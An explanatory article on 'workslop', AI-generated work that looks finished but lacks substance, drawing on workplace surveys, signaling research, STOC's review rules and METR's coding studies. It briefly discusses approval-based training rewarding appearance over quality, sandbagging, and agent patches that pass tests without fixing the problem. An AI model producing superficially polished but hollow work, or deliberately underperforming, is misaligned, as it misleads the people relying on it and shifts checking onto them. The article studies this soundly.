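# AI assistants that produce the appearance of useful work without its substance

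## What is AI work that looks finished but is of little use?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write reports, slide decks, summaries and code on request. Some of this work looks finished but does little to advance the task, and the person who receives it has to interpret it, correct it or redo it. Since September 2025 people have called such material *workslop*. It is partly a management problem, because somebody decides to pass the work on, and partly an AI safety problem, because assistants are usually trained on people's approval, which may favour work that looks good over work that is good.

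One example is a business plan of more than twenty pages that a colleague posts for the team to look over before a meeting the next morning. It has a clear table of contents, industry trends, a user analysis, a comparison with competitors and a plan of action. The person who has to carry it out finds problems within ten minutes of reading. Nobody can find a source for the market figures. The plan describes a competitor's new feature that does not exist. The users' "pain points" would fit any industry, and there is no budget, schedule or staffing. At the meeting, the colleague calls the plan a first draft and asks everyone else to fill in the details.

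*那些用AI“快速交差”的人，正在毁掉职场。* (2026), an article on Huxiu by the Chinese recruitment firm Liepin, describes an employee called Lin who pastes the week's data into an AI tool every Friday and sends out a polished report saying that user activity is rising. His managers are content for weeks. Then, as the company prepares to spend more on advertising because of the rise, a supervisor happens to look at the raw data and finds that the apparent rise came only from a change in how activity was counted. The report took Lin ten minutes, but the supervisor spends an afternoon working out whether to believe it and rechecks a month of earlier reports. Liepin's characters are types rather than real people, so the times only illustrate the problem.

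Researchers at Stanford's Social Media Lab and at BetterUp, a coaching company, introduced the word *workslop* in the *Harvard Business Review*. MacLellan (2025), in *AI promised to revolutionize productivity. Instead, ‘workslop’ is a giant time suck*, gives their definition: AI-generated content that "masquerades as good work" but "lacks the substance to meaningfully ...". The researchers' central point is that workslop moves effort from its creator to its receiver, as they describe in a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *‘Workslop’*. MacLellan relays an example from a project manager whose supervisor sent her such work. The project manager felt unable to complain, so she did the job herself while her other projects waited.

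BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* defines workslop more briefly, as content that looks good but lacks substance, on a page that also advertises the company's remedy. The longer definition is better because it mentions a task. A bare table of figures may be all that a colleague who knows the background needs, but no help to one who doesn't. Nobody can tell whether a document is workslop without knowing who has to do what with it. This also makes workslop hard to count. 40% of 1,150 American desk workers told the researchers that they had received some in the past month, but each decided for themselves what counted.

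Workslop is a kind of AI slop, the common name for the low-quality AI-made text, pictures and video found across the internet. In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) doubt that slop has a sharp boundary, but they describe three properties that typical examples share. Typical slop has *superficial competence*. It shows skill that would take real expertise without AI, such as a memo's faultless grammar, but has little substance or intention behind it. It involves *asymmetric effort*, because a simple prompt replaces most of the labour it would otherwise have needed. It is also *mass producible*, even when each item is meant for one person. Lin's weekly reports fit this description well enough. But Kommers and colleagues consider only the maker's effort, with and without AI. The idea of workslop adds the recipient's effort, such as the afternoon the supervisor spent on Lin's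 reports.

They do not think slop is worthless, either. People want more specialised content than human makers can afford to supply, and slop fills some of the gap. Critics have also been wrong about popular culture before. In 1939 the essayist Clement Greenberg dismissed Tin Pan Alley songs and Norman Rockwell's pictures as kitsch, and Americans now treat both as heritage. The argument extends to offices, where employees can use slop to produce documents they do not believe matter. If nobody was going to act on a report, writing it in ten minutes saves time. The defence is much weaker for the business plan, because a colleague has to carry it out, whereas anyone can scroll past a silly video.

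### What polish used to tell a reader

Bad memos existed before AI, as Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* points out. But they used to be easier to spot. Writing twenty clean pages took days, and someone who spends days on a plan has usually thought about it. Writing tidy code with sensible names and working tests took skill. In an essay on workslop and incentives, Fahn and Li argue that length, polish and coherence used to track effort loosely, and that because of AI they no longer do.

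In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signaling, a signal is informative when it takes effort to send and takes less effort for people who have the quality it indicates. A capable programmer can write a specific job application more easily than a weak programmer can, so a specific application is evidence of ability. It stops being evidence if anyone can write one without effort.

There is evidence of this in hiring. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where freelancers bid for one-off tasks by submitting a price and a short written proposal. They used a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) to judge how well each proposal was tailored to the job, and click records to estimate how long the freelancer had worked on it. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored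 improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring was useful to employers because it predicted effort, and effort predicted a successful job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted who would complete the work. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, freelancers tended to have spent less effort on the better-tailored ones.

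Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, followed the same platform through the launch of that tool in April 2023. They measured tailoring more simply, by the overlap in keywords between letter and job post. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers could not tell which letters were written with it. Employers turned to freelancers' records of past jobs, which are harder to fake.

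It is less certain how much damage this does. When Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals carry no information, the most able fifth of freelancers won work 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues, who studied the real market for some months, found no change in total hiring, completed jobs or wages. Both findings can be right, since totals may stay the same while different people get the jobs. Nobody has to build on a cover letter, however, so extending the result to reports and code is an inference, though a fairly safe one. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that in science a hurried study with thin results can now be written as confidently as a serious one, and that reviewers have to work harder to see past the prose.

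Readers have started looking for signs that AI-assisted work was not checked. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,534 knowledge workers at Microsoft and asked, among other things, what counts as good and bad practice when a co-worker uses AI. In their answers, 76 people treated stock formatting and phrasing as a sign that nobody had reviewed the work. That sign may not stay reliable. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) describes workers who plant small errors in AI text so that it will pass as their own.

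### Mistakes, inventions, flattery and sandbagging

A document can be workslop without containing a false sentence. In another of Huxiu's examples, a manager types a few keywords into an AI tool and sends a product manager the resulting performance review, which advises her to strengthen her big-picture thinking and her work across departments. The review contains no errors, but she spends a week guessing what the manager meant. By contrast, a plan with one wrong price may be very useful once somebody fixes the price.

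Such work often contains fabricated facts, which AI researchers call hallucinations. The competitor's imaginary feature in the business plan is an example, while the missing budget is a different kind of fault. Fabrications can also appear in work that has some substance. In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report that cited nonexistent papers. The report had cost A$440,000, according to *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025). Fahn and Li concede that its broad conclusions may still have been defensible.

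Sycophancy, or flattery, is a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them. Workslop is a separate problem because it concerns the quality of the work rather than the user's opinions, and a model that often contradicts a user can still hand over a report without substance. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, means that a model does worse than it can, for instance to look less capable in a test. The business plan may instead be the best the model could do without access to the company's accounts. The plan would look the same in either case, so telling them apart requires checking whether the same model does better under different conditions.

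### The model's part and the sender's part

A hollow plan reaches a colleague through a model and a person, and people who complain about workslop often run their contributions together.

The model contributes weak work that looks strong. In the Kansas Press Association opinion piece *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh likens using AI to supervising a very fast and polished intern, whose good and bad work come in the same confident voice with few hints about where to look harder. A draft that marked its market figures as unsourced and its budget as missing would be no better as a plan, but it would take the next reader far less effort to deal with.

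The sender passes on an AI draft without reading it. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, calls the result "slop grenades", as Southern (2026) reports in *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers*. Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed Microsoft employees and counted the written answers of roughly 990 of them. Of these, 630 (63.6%) said that a sender should at least read and verify AI-assisted work before sharing it, and 187 (18.9%) said that skipping this step shifts the burden to the reader. The question was open-ended, so respondents raised these points unprompted, but they all work for one technology company.

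Senders' laziness is only part of the explanation. Fahn and Li note that employers reward visible deliverables, while checking is slow and mostly invisible. One Microsoft employee admitted to dumping work into the AI tool like everybody else, "because they tell me to". The polish that misleads the recipient has also often misled the sender first. Another respondent complained of drafts in which "the confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics".

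The remedy depends on whether the model made weak work look good or a person sent its work on unread. If staff must read what they send, the model can still disguise weak work, and the checking only moves from the recipient back to the sender. Better training for the model would not stop somebody from forwarding a draft unread, even a draft that makes its weaknesses plain. Measuring how much each problem contributes takes experiments on the models themselves, because recipients see only the document and can't tell a survey which one caused it.

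### How ratings train a model

A language model begins as a program that predicts the next piece of text, which its developers fit to an enormous body of writing. This makes it fluent without making it especially helpful. Developers then train it further on judgments of its answers. Approval-based training is a general name for this, and the main form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Since nobody could rate every answer by hand, developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the ratings. In the standard version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

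1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means a chance of about 73%. The developers then have the language model write many answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes a variant in which another AI system supplies the judgments, following written rules. It also lists two assumptions behind RLHF: that raters recognise good work, and that the reward model represents their preferences accurately.

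The score is a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. Proxies are prone to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers this law among the hazards of RLHF. For some tasks, a program can check the work without anyone's opinion, by running code against tests or verifying a mathematical proof line by line. A business plan is a *hard-to-check task* because neither a program nor a quick look can establish whether it is good.

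AI assistants are increasingly *agents*, which use tools to carry out a task over many steps. An agent might search the web, open spreadsheets and run calculations before writing a report, and a busy user may read only the report. Researchers compare models and agents using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The meaning of a score depends heavily on that rule, especially on whether the grader only looks at the work or tries to use it.

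*Perceived quality* is how good a piece of work seems to someone who hasn't used it or fully checked it. *Downstream value* is what the work is worth once somebody uses it, minus the effort of checking and repairing it and the harm from any errors that everyone missed. In a hypothetical example from Liepin's article, a writer saves two hours and the recipient loses four, so the team loses two hours even before counting any missed errors. Lin's report had high perceived quality for weeks, but if the supervisor had not looked at the raw data, the missed error would have cost an advertising budget.

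A supervisor who cannot tell Lin's good reports from his bad ones has to check the good ones too. It is also hard to know when to stop checking. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, quotes Feigh as saying that people generally know when something they are making is done, but a person checking somebody else's draft does not know whether it contains an error, let alone where.

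## How common is it in offices and peer review, and who pays for it?

Most of the figures cited about workslop come from one survey of 1,150 American desk workers, which BetterUp and Stanford ran in August and September 2025. Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) published the results in *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*, and BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* summarises them for employers. In the survey, 40% of workers had received workslop in the past month, and 53% admitted sending some. Workers estimated that workslop made up 15.4% of all the work they received, and they lost 1 hour and 56 minutes to each incident.

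*Is there an AI workslop problem?* (Collins, 2025) reproduces the survey question, which didn't use the word "workslop". It asked about work that "you believe is AI-generated" and that looks complete but is unhelpful, low quality "and/or seems like the sender didn't put in enough effort". A note added that such work might be overly long or fancy, or might have "sounded different than normal". A useful memo that struck its reader as lazy would therefore count, as would a bad memo that a colleague with a stiff writing style wrote without AI. AI work polished enough to escape suspicion would not count, nor would an error that nobody had noticed yet. Lin's managers, who were happy with his weekly reports until somebody looked at the raw data, would have answered no. The survey therefore can't show whether the true share is higher or lower than 40%.

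The 53% figure also needs careful interpretation. In a follow-up, *Why People Create AI “Workslop”*, Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026) explain that they asked people how much of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low effort or low quality. The 53% includes everyone who said at least some of it was, and one in ten respondents said half or more. Axios had earlier reported a much lower figure, 18% of those who use AI at work. The two figures may reflect different thresholds. Saying that a little of one's AI-assisted work was low effort is a minor admission, and few people could honestly deny the same of their unaided writing.

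### The nine-million-dollar estimate

BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, and at $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people. The calculation is short:

$186 × 12 months × 10,000 employees × 40% affected = $8.93 million.

According to the follow-up, 41% of respondents could recall a specific instance. Using that share gives a total of $9.15 million, which would explain the "over $9 million" in many accounts. The $186 must apply only to affected employees, since applying it to all 10,000 would give $22.3 million.

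| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of staff affected | 40% | Recipients' belief that AI produced the work, and their opinion of it |
| Time lost | 1 hour 56 minutes per incident | Recipients' memory |
| Value of that time | Part of the $186 | Salaries that respondents reported |
| Size of the organisation | 10,000 | An illustration |

Every input except the last is something a worker guessed, remembered or reported about themselves. The published figures are also hard to reconcile. If an affected employee deals with one incident a month, then $186 for 1 hour and 56 minutes values their time at $96 an hour, or about $200,000 a year. *Workslop*, an academic preprint by the same team (Liebscher, Lee and colleagues, 2026), gives a monthly total of 3.4 hours. That lowers the rate to a more believable $55 an hour and implies slightly fewer than two incidents a month. But if two incidents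 make up 15.4% of the work a person receives, the total is only about a dozen pieces of work a month, emails included, and many desk workers receive that many in a morning. Perhaps respondents reported the time for an incident that had particularly annoyed them, but based the percentage on a general impression.

A bigger problem is that the $9 million leaves out whatever the senders saved. Another BetterUp page, *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”*, gives slightly different numbers (1,004 respondents and 1 hour 51 minutes) and a rarely quoted comparison: dealing with workslop took about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work. The sender would therefore have needed about an hour and a half, and saved most of it. The organisation as a whole lost the 20 minutes, plus the time the sender spent producing the draft. Leaving the sender's time aside, that is less than a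 fifth of the headline cost, or roughly $1.6 million for the firm of 10,000. The rest is work that moved from the sender to the recipient. The 20 minutes is also a guess, and moving the work can do its own harm, because the recipient has other projects and often lacks the background to do the job well. But BetterUp's description of the $9 million as "a floor, not a ceiling" is hard to defend, because it takes account of missing costs, such as staff turnover, but not the missing savings.

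Collins raises a different objection, that measuring AI's effect on these workers requires knowing what their colleagues would have sent them without it. He has certainly spent more than two hours a month repairing bad work by humans, and he suspects that people who use AI to produce slop would have produced slop anyway. The researchers also didn't ask respondents about good AI-assisted work they had received or time they had saved. He concludes that the study has not measured any destruction of productivity. He is right that it doesn't measure the net effect, though recipients still spent those hours on bad work. The evidence from freelance job proposals gives some reason to expect that AI has increased the amount of bad work, since it removed the effort that used to limit the supply of polished filler, but the survey can't confirm this. Collins also notices that about a tenth of respondents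 said workslop made the sender seem *more* creative, capable and intelligent, which suggests that some of them were clicking without reading.

BetterUp sells coaching, and its chief executive co-authored the follow-up. That doesn't make the data wrong, and a Stanford professor helped lead the research, but the commercial interest shows in the advice. BetterUp tells employers that trust within a team "reduces workslop by 61%", but a survey taken at one moment can only show that people who trust their teams report sending less of it. The preprint is more careful, reporting that sending workslop was more common among people who trusted AI highly, had little control over how they used it, had an employer who encouraged its use, or felt unsafe speaking up at work. Alex Liebscher, one of the researchers, told AB magazine that "indiscriminate encouragement" of AI was among the strongest predictors.

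Reports that repeat the figure mostly leave out its caveats. The summary at the top of *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* (Herrera, 2026) says low-quality output costs companies "$9M a year in rework".

### What later surveys add

The preprint reports that 38% of 962 desk workers had received workslop and 52.7% had sent some. The figures and the research team are nearly the same as in the original report, so the two reports may well describe the same respondents and should not count as independent findings.

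Better corroboration comes from JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) analysed an anonymous internal survey of 412 of its employees. Of the 299 who answered a question about it, 55% had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and it took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. That comes to about seven hours a month, twice the preprint's figure. But the question covered any suspected AI material, good or bad, and only 3% of respondents had not used any of the company's AI tools that week. JetBrains doesn't sell coaching and, if anything, has an interest in playing the problem down, since it builds AI coding tools.

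The survey of Microsoft employees by Choudhuri and colleagues is better evidence of what the extra work consists of than of how common it is. The 187 people (18.9%) who described work shifting to recipients brought it up unprompted, so the percentage is a poor measure of how many had experienced it. Recipients had to verify claims, cut through needless length, or redo work that they could have asked an AI tool to do themselves. One called it disrespectful when a colleague "makes me do more work understanding what they're sending" than it took to create. Another was insulted to get his own question back with an AI answer attached, having presumably asked the AI already. In a separate interview, an employee recalled asking an AI tool for a summary and getting "a totally new 9-page document". Only about one in ten of the people invited to the survey responded, and those with a grievance may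 have been more likely to respond.

Other recent figures are harder to use. Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* reports that figure for time spent fixing AI output, from a survey by Zapier, which sells automation software. Employees with AI training spent more time refining output than those without it, and were far more likely to think the trade-off worthwhile, which suggests that many of these hours went on people's own drafts. ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI ‘workslop’* treats the time as waste, but also quotes a defence of it as "the cost of doing more meaningful work faster". Repairing a draft before sending it is exactly what the Microsoft respondents want people to do, so the repair time is a symptom of workslop only if the recipient has to spend it.

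In November 2026 the Israeli news site Walla (2026) reported an international study in which about 66% of workers had to spend extra time checking colleagues' faulty AI output. That is the highest share in any of these surveys, but it comes without a period or a number of hours, so it could include workers who lost only an afternoon in a year. The headline of Cawley (2026), *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work*, makes a much larger claim, which would need very good evidence to be believable. Taken literally, it would mean that a full-time employee spends more than twenty hours a week on corrections, over four times Zapier's upper figure and twelve times the JetBrains average.

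The evidence suggests that very roughly half of office workers now deal with such material, and that it takes those affected a few hours a month. Nobody has yet measured the problem without relying on recipients' memory and suspicions.

### Who ends up paying

Managers receive more workslop than their staff do. BetterUp found that 54% of managers had received it, against 38.5% of other employees. At JetBrains, 73% of team leads had handled suspected AI material, compared with 50% of everyone else, but the leads reported no greater benefit from AI. Managers' greater exposure makes sense, because much of their job is reading what other people have written. Some managers in MacLellan redid a subordinate's project themselves, while others sent it back for heavy revision.

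Workslop is harder to send back when it comes from someone more senior. According to Fortune (2025), just under half of workslop passes between colleagues at the same level, 18% comes from people who report to the recipient, and 16% comes from managers or others higher up. The project manager who quietly did her supervisor's work is an example of someone who received it from above.

Sending hollow work also harms the sender's reputation if recipients notice. About half of recipients in the BetterUp and Stanford survey thought less of the sender's ability, 42% thought the sender less trustworthy, and 32% did not want to work with that person again. In a later article, Fortune (2025) reported that a third tell their teammates about it. These reactions should discourage hollow work, but only imperfectly, because recipients punish whatever looks like unreviewed AI output. A careful person whose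 prose resembles it may be penalized too, while a careless one with a better prompt is not. Distrust also carries over to later work. One Microsoft employee said that after an incident "I'll be on guard for any future work from that person", which means more checking even when the later work is good. In the follow-up by Niederhoffer and colleagues, an engineer resented his team so much for the bugs in its AI-written code that he left with two days' notice.

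Surveys of colleagues don't measure the burden outside the office. Axios reports that health care providers told the researchers about patients who bring them long AI-generated reports, diagnosing their own conditions from fitness-tracker data with no real medical basis. A doctor can't safely ignore such a report and has to spend time reading it. Some firms also pay outsiders to fix the work, and Southern notes that demand for AI cleanup is rising on freelance marketplaces.

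Clients with a contract can ask for their money back if they discover the problem, whereas an employee who receives a hollow memo from her supervisor can't bill anyone for her time. Even so, a refund may not cover the whole loss. Deloitte's report for the Australian government cost the equivalent of about US$289,000, according to eWeek's *AI Tools Flood Workplaces With ‘Workslop’*. The government got only part of that back, and the fee doesn't include any time people spent tracing references that led nowhere.

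### What the same tools save

The time spent handling colleagues' suspected AI material looks smaller beside the time people say AI saves them. JetBrains asked its technical staff about the coding agents they had used that week. In 91% of evaluations, they said the agent had saved time, and the median saving was 10 hours. That is six times the average time spent handling the suspected AI material.

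The comparison is uneven, though. The 10 hours is a median among users of coding agents, the 1.6 hours is an average from a wider group, and the question about savings left out time spent on colleagues' AI material. The savings are also estimates, and people can misjudge them badly. Agarwal and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they were faster. Their own records from JetBrains show that engineers made only about 10% more commits (saved changes to the code) in weeks when they used twice as much AI, measured by the amount of text processed. Commits miss much of what engineers do, including research and planning. But 59% of the survey's evaluations listed "experiments and learning that have not yet brought tangible value" among the benefits, so a good part of the saving had not yet produced anything a colleague could use.

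The polling company Gallup found a more modest pattern among American employees. Frequent AI users say they spend less time searching and writing since they began using it, while most report no change in collaboration or mental effort (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). The lack of change in collaboration might suggest that hollow AI documents aren't common in every office. But frequent users are also the people most likely to send such documents, and they don't find out when a recipient repairs one without telling them.

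Scientists also report large time savings. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and the average reported saving was nearly seven hours a week. Google has as much interest in that figure as BetterUp has in its own. But about 41% of the scientists also said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The study concludes that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking.

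A backlog of untested hypotheses shows that AI can speed up one stage of work without speeding up the next. The backlog isn't workslop, since an untested idea may be excellent. A scientist with too many ideas also has much more reason to stop generating them than an employee who can send surplus work to somebody else, because she usually has to test them in her own laboratory.

### How recipients push the cost back

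One response is to make senders say what they did. In the Microsoft survey, 118 respondents (11.9%) wanted to be told when a colleague had used AI and how much of the work it had done, partly so that they could judge how closely to read. In another 48 answers (4.8%), people asked for something more useful, an account of which sources and claims the sender had checked and what remained open. A few people were happy to receive rough AI drafts if they were labelled as rough. But 50 respondents (5.0%) rejected special disclosure altogether. Some thought AI too ordinary to mention, and one considered it irresponsible *not* to use it.

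Many workers hide their use of AI. Lockey and Gillespie surveyed 32,352 workers in 47 countries and found that 61% had avoided revealing when they used AI and 55% had passed off AI-generated material as their own. They have a reason to hide it, since earlier research cited by Choudhuri and colleagues found that people who disclosed their AI use lost trust and seemed less competent to others. Voluntary disclosure therefore penalises workers who are open about using AI and favours those who hide it, unless they are caught. Rules that bind a whole team should reduce this penalty, because disclosure would no longer single anyone out. Choudhuri and colleagues want teams to agree on such rules and suggest attaching a short summary to each piece of work, listing who is accountable for it, what AI contributed, what has been checked and by whom, and which questions are unresolved. An AI tool could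 draft the summary for the sender to confirm, but a sender who does not read the work may not read the summary either.

Some recipients resent the label "AI-generated content, please verify". Only 14 of the Microsoft respondents (1.4%) brought it up, but they were angry about it. One wrote that senders who attach it are "subcontracting the work to ME", and asked why anyone should proofread something that its sender had no time to proofread. The warning applies equally to every sentence, so the recipient has to check the whole document. A note such as "I checked the prices but not the market figures" would show the reader where to look and that the sender had done part of the job. Still, the anger seems a little unfair, because even the general warning is honest and leaves readers better off than if they assumed somebody had checked the document.

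The problem is worse in academic peer review, where reviewers usually work unpaid and can't dismiss a submission as hollow until they have read enough of it to be sure. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for its 2027 edition. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, its programme committee (2026) argues that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may still use AI.

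The rules make it harder and riskier to submit a paper that its authors don't understand. The video replaces fluent prose as a signal of understanding, in Spence's sense, because explaining a proof is much easier for somebody who follows it. An author can still read out a script that an AI wrote, though, and viewers can't question a recording. Public submission puts authors' reputations at risk as soon as they submit, whereas previously only the reviewers would have seen a bad paper.

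The rules have not kept submissions down. The two previous editions of STOC drew about 800 each, and in November 2026 the public list for STOC 2027 showed 1,665, even with the cap of five papers per author already in force. Some of the increase may be good work that AI helped people finish, but reviewers still have to read twice as many papers. The cap also has no effect on authors who would have submitted only two.

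Others in the field want to reduce what authors gain by publishing so much. In *How Will We Judge?*, Lance Fortnow (November 2026) describes a proposal by a group of theory faculty that academic hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them.

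## What happens when AI-written code has to be reviewed and maintained?

Open-source software projects have much the same problem as the reviewers for STOC, but they keep better records. A programmer who wants to change a project submits a *pull request*, a proposed set of edits with a description. A *maintainer*, someone who decides what enters the project and keeps it working, reviews the request and either merges it into the code or rejects it. The request, the discussion and any later repairs usually stay public, so researchers can follow a piece of AI work after its author has handed it over, instead of asking recipients what they remember.

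In March 2026, METR, a non-profit institute that evaluates AI models, published a study that used software maintainers to examine SWE-bench Verified, a popular measure of coding ability. The benchmark consists of 500 real problems that people had reported in twelve open-source projects. An agent gets the report and the project's code and writes a patch (a set of edits), which counts as a success if it passes automated tests, whatever a human reviewer would think of it. For the study, four active maintainers of three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests from five models, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

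Maintainers differ in their tastes, and a project's standards change, so METR also measured how often maintainers reject good human work. It mixed in 47 human-written patches for the same problems, all of which the projects had originally merged. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. The models' adjusted scores were still 24.2 percentage points lower than their scores on the automated tests, compared with about 35 points lower without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

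For each rejection, the maintainer gave a main reason. Some patches passed the tests but did not solve the reported problem. Others solved it but broke something elsewhere, or worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases in which its passing patches did not work properly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 later improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than Anthropic's models. Maintainers have reason to reject working code for its style, because they will have to read and change it for years.

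METR doesn't conclude that agents can't produce mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets feedback and tries again, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults. The maintainers had no automated test runs because they were reviewing old versions of the code. They may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would raise the baseline and make the AI patches look worse. However, METR told them to overlook missing tests, which made the AI patches easier to accept. No model in the study is newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24-point gap doesn't measure current agents. METR found weak signs that the gap was widening, but they mostly disappear when only models that were the best available at release are counted.

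### Slower with AI, while feeling faster

A patch that can't be merged as it stands takes up someone's time. METR had already measured such demands on developers' time in the randomised trial that Agarwal and colleagues cite. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and two Claude models of the time.

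Earlier studies often counted lines of code or pull requests, which AI can increase without anybody getting more done. In this study, the developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI, so writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces would not make them look more productive.

The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, the developers had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a reduction of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

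Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds to see how the developers spent their time. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. The share with no visible activity also rose slightly. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9% of their time and waiting took 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most developers reported making major changes to its code.

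These developers checked the AI's work before anyone else had to, as many of the Microsoft respondents wish their colleagues would. The quality of their pull requests was similar with and without AI, so the work of dealing with weak drafts fell mainly on the person who had asked for them. The tools didn't save time even though the developers weren't passing that work on to colleagues.

It isn't clear why the developers misjudged this so badly. They predicted reasonably well which tasks would take long (the correlation between forecast and actual time was about 0.6), so a poor general sense of time doesn't explain it. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time feel shorter. Even among experts who had just done the work, a self-reported time saving could be wrong by 40 percentage points.

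The slowdown may not extend far beyond this setting. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had high standards, and the developers knew them thoroughly, which left the AI less to contribute. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with AI saving a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. More than half of the participants had never used Cursor, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) suspected that they were still at the start of a steep learning curve. The one developer with over 50 hours of Cursor experience did work faster with it. Nate Rush, who worked on the trial, replied that earlier studies had found time savings among people with no more experience than these participants. He accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, which the trial could not test.

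### Why the newer figures are less certain

In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new recruits. The intervals run from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new recruits, so both include no effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the same data, estimates a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

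METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because people who valued AI most had begun to avoid the experiment. More developers refused to do half of their work without AI, and METR was paying them $50 an hour, down from $150. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. Others ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

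METR thinks the true speedup is larger than its estimates because the missing tasks are probably those on which AI helps most. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that newer models cause "material acceleration". This is probably right, but part of the evidence is what developers said about their own speed, which the first trial gives good reason to distrust. Their refusal to work without AI is better evidence because they gave up money by refusing. But people also give up money to avoid tedium, and one participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

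Even the first trial's result depends on which average is used. Lijo (2026) reanalysed METR's published data in *Counting the Bandages* and reproduced the 19% slowdown. This figure averages proportional changes, so a task that takes half as long with AI cancels out one that takes twice as long. For total hours, the same data give a slowdown of 24%. For example, if two tasks would each take two hours by hand, but with AI one takes one hour and the other takes four, the average proportional change is zero while the total rises from four hours to five. Most of the difference between the two figures arises because times in the trial varied more with AI than without it. A simpler calculation gives 34%, but only because the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI happened to be longer.

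Neither average shows how often AI helps. Developers did each task only once, with or without AI, so nobody can know how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. If the higher figure is right, AI usually saved time, but the time lost on a minority of tasks exceeded the savings. He also finds that a method better suited to a sample of only 16 developers gives an interval that just includes zero. The 19% slowdown is therefore less certain than its fame suggests, though the developers' belief that they had saved 20% still looks far too optimistic.

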